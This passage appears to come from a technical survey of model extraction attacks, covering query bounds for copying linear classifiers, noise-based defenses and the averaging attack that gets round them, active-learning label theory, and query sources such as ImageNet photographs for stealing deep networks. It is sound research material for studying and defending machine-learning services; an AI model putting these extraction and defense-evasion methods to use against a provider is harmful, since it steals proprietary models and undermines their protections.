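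For binary features they therefore settled for finding a message that gets past the filter with few changes to the spam. Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message and gradually makes it more like the spam, checking each time that the filter still lets it through. The final message differs from the original spam by at most twice the smallest possible number of words. They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words to add or remove, the median run took 261,000 queries against a naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against a maximum-entropy filter. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the smallest number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. However, 16% of the runs against the first filter and 28% against the second failed at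 the start because the algorithm found no word that changed the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek say that they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyze, not to save queries.

### Cutting the version space

An attacker can use fewer queries by learning about all the weights at once. The version space is the set of directions that fit every answer so far. Each answer rules out the directions on one side of a plane through the center of the sphere, leaving a patch of the sphere bounded by these planes. Ideally, each query would cut this patch in half, but measuring its area in many dimensions is very hard.

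Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, replace the patch with the largest ellipsoid that fits all the answers. Let μ be the ellipsoid's center and S a matrix that describes the lengths and directions of its axes. If the i-th query x_i received the answer y_i, their method solves

maximize log det S, subject to y_i (μ·x_i) ≥ ‖S x_i‖ for every i, and ‖μ‖ ≤ 1.

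The first condition requires every point in the ellipsoid to be consistent with every answer. The problem is convex, so standard software solves it quickly. Solving a simplified version, which keeps the ellipsoid's axes parallel to the feature axes, took two seconds for 100 features and 1,000 queries.

Any query x at a right angle to μ cuts the ellipsoid in half, because each direction w in the ellipsoid has a mirror image 2μ − w on the other side of the center, and the two classify x oppositely when μ·x = 0. But a series of such cuts can leave a long, thin ellipsoid that still contains directions far apart despite its tiny volume. The method therefore chooses, among these queries, the one that cuts across the ellipsoid's longest axis. It can also use the k longest axes to produce k queries at once, which helps an attacker who has to wait for each answer.

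In tests with 25, 50 and 75 features, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the geometric error after m queries was about e^(−m/2d), but they did not prove this rate. At this rate, reaching an error of ε takes about 2d · ln(1/ε) queries. They also report that for 25 features and an error of 10⁻⁴, their method needs less than 3% of the queries that uncertainty sampling needs. The formula gives about 460 queries for their method, which implies more than 15,000 for uncertainty sampling. Their test runs stopped at 1,000 queries, so they presumably extrapolated the curve for uncertainty sampling.

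### One plane at a time

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) introduces dimension coupling, which divides the problem into d − 1 searches, each in a two-dimensional plane. The answers to queries in a plane depend only on the projection of w onto that plane. The direction of this projection is a point on a circle, and binary search finds it.

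Suppose the weights are 3, 4 and 12. The attacker first searches with the third feature set to zero and finds the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives the ratio 3 : 4. The attacker then treats this direction as a single combined feature and searches the plane that contains it and the third feature's axis. This second search gives the ratio 5 : 12, because the combined feature has a weight of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Together the two ratios give 3 : 4 : 12. Each further feature requires one more search.

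Without noise, a search takes log₂(π/ε) queries, rounded up, to find its direction to within ε. Chen and colleagues prove that if every search is this accurate, the final error is at most 5(d − 1)ε. An attacker who wants a final error of 10⁻⁴ with 64 features must therefore make each search 315 times as accurate as that, which takes 24 queries per search and 1,512 in total. Chen and colleagues state the query bound as d · log(1/ε), where ε is the error of a single search. If ε is instead the final error, the bound is of order d · log(d/ε).

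### How few queries could be enough

For a lower bound, we can measure how much of the sphere a single copy is accurate enough for. Counting the functions in the class gives no bound here, because there are infinitely many directions. A copy ŵ is good enough for every victim model whose direction lies within ε of it, and these directions form a small cap on the sphere. On an ordinary sphere, halving the cap's radius divides its area by about four. In d dimensions, it divides the area by about 2^(d−1), and a cap of radius ε covers at most ½ε^(d−1) of the sphere.

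As in the general counting bound, q one-bit answers lead to at most 2^q different copies. Their caps must cover the whole sphere, so

2^q · ½ε^(d−1) ≥ 1, and therefore q ≥ 1 + (d − 1) · log₂(1/ε).

In *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning*, Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009) obtain the same growth with a packing argument, counting how many caps fit on the sphere without overlapping. With 64 features and an error of 10⁻⁴, the formula above gives 839 queries.

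Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested how close real attacks come to this bound. They trained linear classifiers on public data sets and answered the queries themselves. Their figure of 900 queries, or $0.09, comes from the largest classifier, which had 64 features and classified images of handwritten digits. The version-space method used that many queries to copy it to within 10⁻⁴, which is 7% above the lower bound. For an error of 10⁻³, it needed 700 queries, compared with a bound of 629. Reducing the error tenfold therefore took 200 more queries, which cost $0.02.

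These experiments stopped as soon as the true error fell below the target, but a real attacker can't observe the true error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore also tried stopping when the copy had barely changed over 20 consecutive rounds. On the digits, this rule stopped after 503 queries, when the error was still 0.0073. It worked better on a wine data set, where it stopped after 130 queries with an error of 0.0012. An attacker who needs high precision would do better to use the formulas to set the number of queries in advance.

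They also ran Lowd and Meek's line searches and compared the number of queries with the number dimension coupling needed for an error of 0.01. The last column below is calculated from the ratios they report.

| Data set | Line-search queries | Geometric error of the line-search copy | Dimension-coupling queries for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 189 | 0.071 | about 113 |
| Breast Cancer | 940 | 0.162 | about 295 |
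| Digits | 1,879 | 0.665 | about 717 |

The line searches used 1.7 to 3.2 times as many queries and still produced much worse copies. An error of 0.665 corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees, so the copy of the digits classifier would disagree with the original on 22% of evenly spread inputs. Finer line searches would reduce these errors but take even more queries, so the true gap between the methods is larger than the table suggests. (The line searches aim at accurate individual weights, not at a small geometric error.)

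### When the service flips answers at random

A provider could try to stop these attacks by flipping each answer with probability ρ, independently every time. A single wrong answer can ruin a line search, and it makes the version-space method permanently discard the true direction. Chen and colleagues found that the version-space method failed even with a little noise, and they left it out of their noisy tests.

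The simplest remedy is to send each query r times and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this rescues any attack based on query synthesis, as long as ρ is below ½. Suppose the original attack needs q queries and fails with probability at most δ. The share of wrong answers among r repetitions is close to ρ, and the majority is wrong only if this share reaches one half. By a Chernoff bound, the probability of this is at most

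e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8).

The probability that any of the q majorities is wrong is at most q times as large. It falls to δ if

r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ).

If all the majorities are right, the attack receives the same answers as it would without noise. The repeated attack therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ and uses

8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries. The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² arises because the average of r random answers typically deviates from its expected value by about 1/√r, and this deviation has to be smaller than the gap between ρ and one half. The logarithm arises because every one of the q majorities has to be right.

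This remedy is expensive when ρ is close to one half. For the 900-query attack with ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, it takes 1,960 repetitions of each query, or 1.76 million queries in total ($176). Chen and colleagues use a tighter inequality that replaces the 8 with a 2, which reduces the total to 441,000 queries ($44).

The proof also requires the service to add noise independently each time it receives the same input. A provider could instead store its first answer, wrong or not, and return it every time. The attacker would then have to send slightly different inputs instead of repeating the same one.

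Dimension coupling handles noise without repeating queries. In each plane, it starts by treating all directions on the circle as equally likely. Each query splits the circle into two halves with equal total probability. The method multiplies the probabilities in the half that the answer supports by 2(1 − ρ) and those in the other half by 2ρ. With ρ = 0.4, these factors are 1.2 and 0.8, so a wrong answer makes the true direction look less likely but doesn't rule it out, and later answers can correct the mistake. With ρ = 0, the factors are 2 and 0, and the method becomes ordinary binary search.

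Chen and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ρ, a search of this kind takes on the order of log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) queries. Binary search with repetition takes on the order of log(1/ε) · (log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)). In their tests with 1,000 features and equal numbers of queries, dimension coupling had a tenth of the error of repetition at ρ = 0.01 and a thousandth at ρ = 0.2. With 25 or 50 features and ρ = 0.1, it had about a hundredth of the error of random queries, uncertainty sampling or a committee of classifiers.

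Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran dimension coupling on the 64-feature digits classifier with ρ = 0.4 and reached an error of 10⁻⁴ after 36,546 queries, which cost $3.65. This is about 40 times as many queries as are needed without noise, but less than a tenth as many as repetition needs even with the tighter inequality.

It is also close to the least that any attack could use. An answer that is wrong with probability ρ conveys at most

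1 + ρ log₂ ρ + (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, by Claude Shannon's formula for noisy channels. For ρ = 0.4 this is 0.029 bits. An attack that needs 839 bits therefore needs about 29,000 answers, and dimension coupling used only about a quarter more.

As ρ approaches one half, the number of bits per answer shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2ρ)², so the number of queries any attack needs grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². For noise that may differ between inputs but never exceeds ρ, Yan and Zhang (2017), in *Revisiting Perceptron*, prove a lower bound of order d/(1 − 2ρ)² · log(1/ε) and give an algorithm that nearly matches it. An attack can, however, avoid the factor ln(q/δ) that comes from repeating queries.

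Constant noise is a poor defense because it hurts customers far more than attackers. At ρ = 0.4, the service gives every customer the wrong answer 40% of the time, yet this only raises the price of a copy from nine cents to $3.65. At ρ = 0.49, its answers would be hardly better than coin tosses, and by Shannon's formula a copy could still cost as little as $290.

### Noise near the boundary

A provider can do better by concentrating the noise near the boundary. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a defense of this kind in 2014. The provider learns a bell-shaped distribution of classifiers, chosen so that any classifier drawn from it predicts well, and draws a new one for every query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that on 15 data sets the defense typically increased the attackers' geometric error about tenfold without a notable loss of accuracy.

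Suppose the drawn weights are centered on w and have standard deviation σ in every direction. If the input x has length 1 and is at distance z from the boundary, the service flips the answer with probability Φ(−z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 16% at a distance of σ, 46% at σ/10 and 49.6% at σ/100. Far from the boundary, nearly all the drawn classifiers agree, so the answer is reliable.

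The efficient attacks send most of their queries to the unreliable region. To split the remaining candidates evenly, a query x has to be at nearly a right angle to the current copy ŵ, so that ŵ·x is about 0. Its distance from the true boundary is then

|w·x| = |(w − ŵ)·x| ≤ ‖w − ŵ‖,

which is the copy's own error. The better the copy gets, the closer its queries come to the boundary and the more the answers resemble coin tosses. The most efficient queries are therefore also the easiest to corrupt, and a provider can corrupt them while leaving the answers to most customers intact.

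Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed this by measurement. Most inputs generated by the version-space method and by dimension coupling lay very close to the boundary. When they passed dimension coupling's inputs through the defense, the average flip rate was close to one half, and neither method could recover the victim model. Repeating queries doesn't help, because the proof requires every flip rate to stay below one half by some fixed margin. On an input where the flip rate is above one half, more repetitions only make the attacker surer of the wrong answer. Dimension coupling fails for a related reason, which is that it assumes a fixed flip rate. If the attacker sets ρ = 0.1, every nearly random answer multiplies the probability of one half of the circle by 1.8 and that of the other by 0.2, so the method soon concentrates the probability around an arbitrary direction.

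A much cruder attack still works, in which the attacker draws m random inputs x_i of length 1, records the answers y_i, and uses the direction of the sum of the vectors y_i x_i as the copy. Because the noise is symmetric around w, the parts of y_i x_i at right angles to w are as likely to point one way as the other and tend to cancel, while the parts along w add up because each answer is right more often than not. Random inputs also tend to lie well away from the boundary, typically at a distance of about 1/√64 = 0.125 with 64 features, so even if σ is also 0.125, the service flips only a quarter of the answers.

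Estimating the size of both parts shows how many queries this takes:

m ≈ πd(1 + dσ²) / (2ε²).

For 64 features and an error of 0.1, this is about 10,000 queries without noise, and the defense with σ = 0.125 only doubles that number. The attacker doesn't need to know σ exactly, because a short sum indicates that the noise was stronger than assumed, and the version of the attack that Chandrasekaran and colleagues analyze reports failure in that case. Their proof requires many more queries than this estimate, but they note that a hundredth or a thousandth of the proven number can be enough in practice.

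The attack needs many queries because the query count includes a factor of 1/ε². In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiments, the averaging attack on the defended service took up to 10,000 queries ($1) for an error of about 0.1, and about ten million ($1,000) for an error of 0.001. Without the defense, the version-space method reached 0.001 on the digits with 700 queries. However, the averaging attack can send all its inputs as one batch.

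Under this kind of noise, each answer contains only a limited amount of information about w, however the attacker chooses the input. The Cramér-Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of statistical estimates, then implies that an attacker needs on the order of d²σ²/ε² queries. Averaging is within about a factor of two of this limit if σ is at least 1/√d. The defense therefore makes the number of queries grow with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). This does little against an attacker who wants only a rough copy, but a precise copy requires many more queries than it would without noise.

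Averaging fails if the noise is lopsided. Suppose only the first feature has a nonzero weight, and the service flips 40% of the answers when the first two features have the same sign and none otherwise. The errors no longer cancel, so the sum points 34 degrees away from w no matter how many queries the attacker sends. Repetition still works because the flip rate never exceeds 40%. To defeat the fast attacks, a provider has to let the flip rate reach one half for some inputs, and honest customers who send those inputs then get arbitrary answers. If a lender used such a defense, an applicant close to the boundary could be refused and later approved with the same application.

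## How many labels active learning saves when queries come from real data

The efficient attacks on linear classifiers use synthetic inputs, but an attacker with a large stock of real inputs, such as photographs or old loan applications, can choose queries from it instead. The guarantee then covers the error under the distribution D of real inputs, but the attacker can query only inputs drawn from D. The relevant measure is label complexity, the number of labels the attacker requests, because unlabelled inputs require no queries.

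### Querying only where the candidates disagree

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) bases a general method on the stream-based rule that a learner requests only labels it can't work out. If every function in the version space gives an input x the same class, the learner records that class without a query. Otherwise it queries x and deletes every function that gave the wrong class.

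The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which some of the remaining functions disagree. The victim model always stays in the version space, the set of remaining functions, so the recorded classes are correct and no remaining function can have an error larger than the probability of the disagreement region.

Suppose the victim model has a secret threshold of 0.3 and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The disagreement region is the gap between the largest input known to be labeled 0 and the smallest known to be labeled 1, and the method requests labels only for inputs in this gap. The i-th input falls there with probability about 2/i, so the method requests about 16 labels on average from a stream of 2,995 inputs. It produces the same copy as a passive learner that requests all 2,995 labels. Binary search over the sorted inputs would need twelve labels, but it works only for thresholds,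 while this method applies to any hypothesis class.

The learner can test whether x lies in the disagreement region without storing the version space as a list. It trains one model on the answers so far plus x labeled 0, and a second model on the same answers plus x labeled 1. If both models fit all their data, x lies in the disagreement region.

### The disagreement coefficient

The method saves labels if the disagreement region shrinks quickly as the remaining functions get better. The disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures this. Let B(f, r) be the set of functions that differ from the victim model f on at most a fraction r of the inputs. The coefficient is

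θ = the largest value of Pr[ some function in B(f, r) disagrees with f on x ] / r, over all r ≥ ε.

(This θ is unrelated to the secret threshold θ used earlier.) For threshold functions, B(f, r) contains the functions whose thresholds lie within probability r of the true one on either side. They disagree on a region of probability at most 2r, so θ is at most 2.

Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*, give a short proof of how θ enters the label count. Suppose the class has N functions and the disagreement region currently has probability Δ. The learner queries k random inputs from this region. A function whose error exceeds Δ/2θ makes all its mistakes inside the region, so each query exposes it with probability of more than 1/2θ. It survives all k queries with probability at most

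(1 − 1/2θ)^k ≤ e^(−k/2θ).

If k is about 2θ · ln(N/δ), the learner very probably deletes every such function. The remaining functions all lie in B(f, Δ/2θ). By the definition of θ, their disagreement region has probability at most θ · Δ/2θ = Δ/2. Each round therefore at least halves the region's probability, and log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough.

For 1,000 possible thresholds with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the proof gives ten rounds of 49 labels, or 490 in total. The corresponding argument for passive learning gives 9,904. In a class with VC dimension d, a term of order d replaces ln N, apart from logarithmic factors, and the label complexity is about

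θ · d · log(1/ε),

compared with d/ε for passive learning. If θ stays bounded as ε shrinks, the saving is exponential.

This happens for halfspaces through the origin when the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. A halfspace that disagrees with f on a fraction r of the inputs is tilted by an angle of πr, so the disagreement region is a band that extends by this angle on each side of f's boundary. In high dimensions most directions lie close to any given boundary, which makes the band's probability about 2.5√d · r. Dividing by r gives a coefficient of about 2.5√d, or 20 for 64 features. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds at ε = 0.001 are 8,800 labels for the active learner and 64,000 for the passive one. At ε = 10⁻⁶ they are 17,700 and 64 million.

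Real inputs are rarely spread so evenly, but similar savings hold for *log-concave* distributions, which include bell curves and uniform distributions over convex shapes. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) shows that once the inputs are rescaled to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, the coefficient grows at most like log(1/ε) for any fixed number of features. Distributions with somewhat heavier tails behave the same way. If the tails are heavy enough, however, the label count returns to order 1/ε, whatever number of unlabelled inputs is fixed in advance.

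### Victims that rarely return 1

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes very simple classes in which choosing the queries hardly helps. Suppose the victim model returns 1 inside a single interval and 0 elsewhere, like a fraud filter that flags only payments in a narrow range. Let ε = 0.001, and divide the line into 499 slices, each with probability slightly more than 0.002. The victim model might return 1 on exactly one of these slices, or always return 0.

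As with the secret strings of the single-point class, each answer of 0 rules out at most one slice. After 498 queries, one slice and "always 0" can both still fit the answers. These two functions differ on more than 2ε of the inputs, so no copy can be within ε of both. A deterministic attack therefore needs at least 499 labels, however many unlabelled inputs the attacker has. Random choices again barely help, because the chance of success after q queries is at most (q + 1)/499 for a randomly chosen slice. Reaching 95% success therefore takes at least 474 labels.

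A passive learner needs about 1,500 random labels to hit the secret slice with 95% probability. The active learner needs about a third as many, and this ratio stays the same however small ε is, because both numbers grow in proportion to 1/ε. The disagreement coefficient θ reflects the same problem, since it equals 1/ε when the victim model always returns 0. In that case B(f, r) contains every interval of probability up to r, and together these intervals cover the whole line.

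For a victim model that returns 1 on a fraction p of the inputs, θ is the larger of 4 and 1/p. The attacker can query random inputs until one returns 1, which takes 1/p queries on average, and then use binary search to find each end of the interval where the model returns 1. With ε = 0.001, this takes about 32 queries if p is 10% and about 520 if p is 0.2%. The attacker uses almost all of the 520 to find the first positive input. An attacker who already knows a positive input, such as a flagged payment, needs only about 22.

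Hanneke (2012) proved in *Activized Learning* that, without noise, any passive algorithm for a class of finite VC dimension can be turned into an active one that eventually needs far fewer labels for every nontrivial target. For example, with p = 0.2% and ε = 10⁻⁶, the search for the interval still takes about 500 labels and the two binary searches about 42, while a passive learner needs millions. Dasgupta's hard case is consistent with this theorem because the theorem keeps the target fixed as ε shrinks. In Dasgupta's case, the interval shrinks along with ε, so the search takes more and more labels and the savings never appear.

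*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* gives label bounds that hold under every distribution. They depend on the star number, which is the largest possible number of such mutually isolated alternatives. The paper shows that active learning needs fewer labels than passive learning if the star number is far below d/ε. The star number is 2 for thresholds but infinite for intervals. Decision trees can also isolate a tiny region, so their disagreement coefficient can be large. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on it.

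Linear classifiers have the same weakness if they don't have to pass through the origin. Suppose all real inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, and the victim model returns 1 if x₁ > 0.99998. This line cuts off about 0.2% of the circle, so an attacker limited to real inputs has to search for the slice. An attacker who can invent inputs can instead query (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Any line that crosses the circle has at least one of these points on each side, so the four queries find an input of each class, and binary search can then locate the line. Inventing inputs doesn't help with intervals, because queries outside the range of the real data don't reveal where the interval is.

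Sharma shows that a learner of linear classifiers can in principle query a pool of real inputs instead of inventing its own. For halfspaces through the origin, this works if no boundary contains a positive share of the inputs and every narrow cone of directions, or its mirror image, contains some inputs. The learner can then replace each invented query with a real input that points in nearly the same direction, so it needs about d · log(1/ε) labels, ignoring factors logarithmic in d. A similar result holds for other halfspaces if the inputs cover the whole space.

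The pool may have to be impractically large, though. Sharma quotes a lower bound by Diakonikolas and colleagues for general halfspaces and Gaussian inputs. With a pool of m inputs, the learner needs at least on the order of d/(ε · log m) labels. If we set the constants to 1 and ignore further logarithmic factors, reducing the bound to d · log(1/ε) at ε = 0.001 takes a pool of about 10⁶³ inputs. An attacker with a realistic amount of data therefore gets little of the theoretical saving on victim models that rarely return 1.

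### When the substitute's class doesn't contain the victim

So far we have assumed that the victim model belongs to the hypothesis class. Now suppose it may not, and let ν be the smallest error of any function in the class. The attacker aims for an error of at most ν + ε.

A small example shows why mismatch requires many labels. Suppose two candidates remain, and they differ only on a region containing 10% of the inputs, where one always returns 1 and the other always returns 0. The victim model returns 1 on 50.5% of the region, in a pattern too fine for either candidate to follow. The better candidate has an error of 4.95%, so ν is about 0.05. The other has an error of 5.05%, so choosing it adds ε = 0.001 to the error. To tell 50.5% from 49.5% with 95% confidence, the attacker has to query about 27,000 inputs in the region. Only one in ten random inputs falls there, so a passive learner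 needs about 270,000 labels.

In this situation, the active learner generally needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels and the passive learner ν/ε². Both counts grow with 1/ε², so the active learner still saves a factor of about 1/ν, but the saving is no longer exponential. According to *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, Kääriäinen proved that for every ν between 0 and ½, some distributions force any active learner to request on the order of (ν/ε)² labels.

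The method of Cohn and colleagues also fails here, because a single label that disagrees with the best function in the class would make it discard that function. Dasgupta and colleagues still train two models for each new input x, one constrained to output 0 on x and the other to output 1, but they compare the models' errors on all the data so far instead of requiring a perfect fit. If one model is clearly worse, the learner adopts the other model's label for x. If the errors are close, it requests the label. With high probability, the best function in the class agrees with every label the learner adopts without a request.

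In experiments on streams of 10,000 inputs, the algorithm learned thresholds with exponentially fewer labels than inputs when random errors were spread evenly, but only polynomially fewer when the errors were concentrated near the boundary. For intervals, it requested every label for a time roughly proportional to 1/p, and became efficient only afterwards.

Leaving out constants and further logarithmic factors, the two bounds are

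passive: d(ν + ε)/ε²

active: θ · d · (log(1/ε) + ν²/ε²).

The table gives both for linear classifiers with 64 features, evenly spread directions and ε = 0.001. The coefficient falls as ν rises because the mismatched case includes only radii r of at least ν + ε.

| Best possible error ν | θ | Passive bound | Active bound | Passive / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 64,000 | 8,800 | 7.2 |
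| 0.01 | 20 | 704,000 | 135,000 | 5.2 |
| 0.02 | 19 | 1.34 million | 500,000 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 3.26 million | 2.5 million | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.46 million | 6.3 million | 1.0 |

When ν is much larger than ε, the ratio is about 1/(θν), so the advantage disappears as ν approaches 1/θ. The active learner never does much worse than the passive one, since θ cannot exceed 1/(ν + ε).

An attacker who doesn't need to get so close to ν can still save many labels. For ν = ε = 0.001, an error of twice the best possible, the bounds are 128,000 and about 10,000. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the number of labels needed to reach 2ν grows only logarithmically as ν shrinks, provided θ stays bounded. The 1/ε² term comes to dominate as the error drops from 2ν to nearly ν.

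For about two decades, nobody knew whether the factor θ in front of ν²/ε² was necessary. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that it isn't. A new algorithm removes θ from the leading term, making that term smaller than the passive sample complexity by a factor proportional to ν for every hypothesis class. For ν = 0.05 in the table, the leading term drops from about 2.5 million to 160,000, a twentieth of the passive bound. The comparison with passive learning is reliable because *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settled the passive sample complexity up to constants for every fixed ν. The shrinking advantage in the table therefore comes from the older method, not from active learning itself. But the result improves only the leading term, which is zero at ν = 0, so Dasgupta's hard case remains as hard as before.

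*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives a different algorithm, which adapts to the function class and data distribution. It uses at most about log N times as many labels as the best possible algorithm for the same class and distribution, where N is again the number of functions. The paper also proves that doing better in general is NP-hard.

### A victim that never contradicts itself

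Unless the provider adds noise, a victim model always returns the same output for the same input. If the attacker also knows the architecture, meaning the type and size of the model, the victim is in the learner's function class and ν is zero. The learner can then safely discard any function that disagrees with the victim on a single query.

An attacker who guesses the architecture may need fewer labels if the guess is too large than if it is too small. Suppose the 64-feature victim in the table also uses squares and products of pairs of features, so that the best linear copy has an error of 0.05. The passive bound for getting within 0.001 of this error is 3.26 million labels. A class that includes the squares and products has 2,144 weights instead of 64, but it contains the victim model, so the passive bound for an error of 0.001 is only 2.1 million labels. The attacker gets a copy with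 about one-fiftieth of the error for fewer labels. An active learner may gain less from using the larger class, because θ can also be higher there.

Even when the victim lies outside the class, a copy can benefit from the victim's consistency by storing its answer to an input and returning that answer whenever the input appears again. Ben-David and colleagues prove a faster rate of order 1/ε for some classes. This rate relies on such memorization and requires that any two functions in the class differ on at most K inputs. A passive learner then needs about K^(1/3) · d^(2/3)/ε labels, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ. The faster rate helps when the input is a form with a few yes/no questions. But two linear classifiers with real-valued features differ on infinitely many inputs, and the proven worst-case rate for them is still 1/ε². Memorization would also rarely help an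 attacker who copies an image classifier, because the same photograph will hardly ever appear twice.

### Why the bounds don't reach deep networks

The test for the disagreement region fails for large networks because they are too flexible. Ben-David and colleagues cite the well-known finding that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are random. Nearly any new photograph therefore lies in the disagreement region, because one network that fits all the previous labels calls it a cat and another that fits them equally well calls it a dog. A learner following Cohn and colleagues' rule would request almost every label, and the bound with θ would be no better than the passive one.

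In practice, training favors some of the networks that fit the data over others, and most of the networks it finds agree on easy inputs. A useful theory would have to describe the networks that training finds, but nobody can list or bound that set exactly. Cohn and colleagues faced this problem in 1994. They considered querying inputs for which a single trained network's output was between 0.1 and 0.9, but found that training makes networks overconfident in regions without data. In their example, the victim returned 1 inside two separate triangles, and the first random sample contained no positive input from the triangle on the right. After ten more rounds of querying and training, the learner had concentrated on the left triangle and still ignored the other.

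Their alternative was to train two networks that both fit the answers, one returning 1 on as few inputs as possible and the other on as many as possible. The learner queries inputs on which the two differ. The two networks only approximate the version space, because the number of networks needed to describe its limits exactly could grow exponentially with the number of training examples. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that either network is the most extreme one, so the learner may record a wrong class for an input on which the two agree.

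Later algorithms avoid the version space. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) requests each label with a probability that depends on how much the error would rise if the model had to give the other answer. The method needs only a way of training models, but its label bound still contains θ and assumes that training finds the function with the smallest error in the class. If a network can fit either answer equally well, the rise in error is zero, so the method saves no labels here either.

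*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) derives label bounds for active learning with neural networks, but little is known about how large the networks' disagreement coefficient is. Until someone bounds it for networks as they are actually trained, the theory cannot be used to predict how many labels an attacker saves by choosing photographs or sentences instead of drawing them at random. Attacks on deep networks therefore select queries by rules that have no guarantee, based on the confidence of one trained network or the disagreement among a few.

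## Where queries come from: natural, augmented and synthesized inputs

An attacker on a deep network rarely has the victim model's training data, so the query inputs must come from elsewhere. Some attackers collect public photographs or text. Others alter a handful of real examples, or train a program to generate images without any. Querying a public collection is pool-based active learning with a pool from a different distribution than the victim's training data. Generating images is query synthesis. Shafran and colleagues estimate that almost no random input in the space of possible images resembles a real one.

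### Natural inputs from another domain

In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) queried three image classifiers with 120,000 downsized photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and three text classifiers with 89,000 passages from Wikipedia. For comparison, they also sent each victim model 100,000 noise inputs, either images of uniformly random pixels or strings of random words. The victim models returned only hard labels, and each substitute model had the same architecture as its victim.

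| Victim's task | Classes | Agreement with natural inputs | Agreement with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 98.54% | 20.56% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 84.99% | 10.62% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 93.68% | 45.53% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 2 | 86.21% | 75.79% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 86.38% | 53.23% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 90.07% | 35.50% |

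On CIFAR-10, the copy trained on noise did barely better than one that always gives the same answer. The slightly smaller number of noise queries doesn't explain this, since a copy trained on only 10,000 randomly picked photographs reached 63.75% agreement.

Photographs from another domain work because a classifier must assign every input to one of its classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier assigns a lighthouse to one of its ten classes based on the same edges, textures and shapes that it uses to tell ships from trucks, so each output reveals something about how the victim model weighs these features. ImageNet does contain dogs, ships and trucks, so its photographs aren't entirely unrelated to CIFAR-10. The digit results are better evidence that unrelated images work, because photographs of animals and household objects were enough to copy a model that classifies handwritten digits.

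Noise images, by contrast, all produce much the same response in a network, probably because their random pixels average out over any small patch. In *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 model labeled 98.4% of the noise images as frogs and 1.4% as deer, and the digit model labeled 96% of them as a 6. Answers with the CIFAR-10 model's distribution contain about 0.12 bits each, compared with 3.3 bits if all ten classes were equally common. The copy also gets no training examples of most classes.

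An unrelated photograph is more useful as a query if the service returns probabilities instead of only the top label. For a photograph of a lighthouse, "ship 0.4, plane 0.35, truck 0.2" is a better description than "ship". With 10,000 queries and the best selection rule for that budget, probabilities raised agreement between the copy and the original model on CIFAR-10 from 64.20% to 77.29%.

How well a public collection works depends on its variety as well as its subject. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied a CIFAR-10 model with 95.5% test accuracy. Querying it with CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in 100 other classes, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. The best copy reached 66.6% with pictures of house numbers (the SVHN data set) and 37.2% with handwritten digits, because digits contain too few kinds of shape and texture to teach a copy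 to recognize animals. Varied photographs can, however, teach a copy to read digits. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, used CIFAR-10 photographs to copy a house-number model and reached 92.77%, compared with the victim's 95.25%. Pal and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 was a consistently worse source of queries than ImageNet.

The choice of queries matters less for simple tasks. Truong and colleagues trained a copy of the house-number model to over 84% accuracy using completely random images, but the same method fails on CIFAR-10.

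### Random words

Random words did much better than random pixels on the short film reviews, though not on the long ones. With two classes, a constant answer would be right about half the time, so random words gained roughly 26 percentage points over that baseline on the short reviews and 3 on the long ones. Unlike a single pixel, a single word has a meaning that the victim model has learned to use. Length may explain the difference between the two kinds of review. The short ones average 20 words, so one word such as "dull" can decide the classification, while the classification of a 237-word review depends more on how the sentences fit together.

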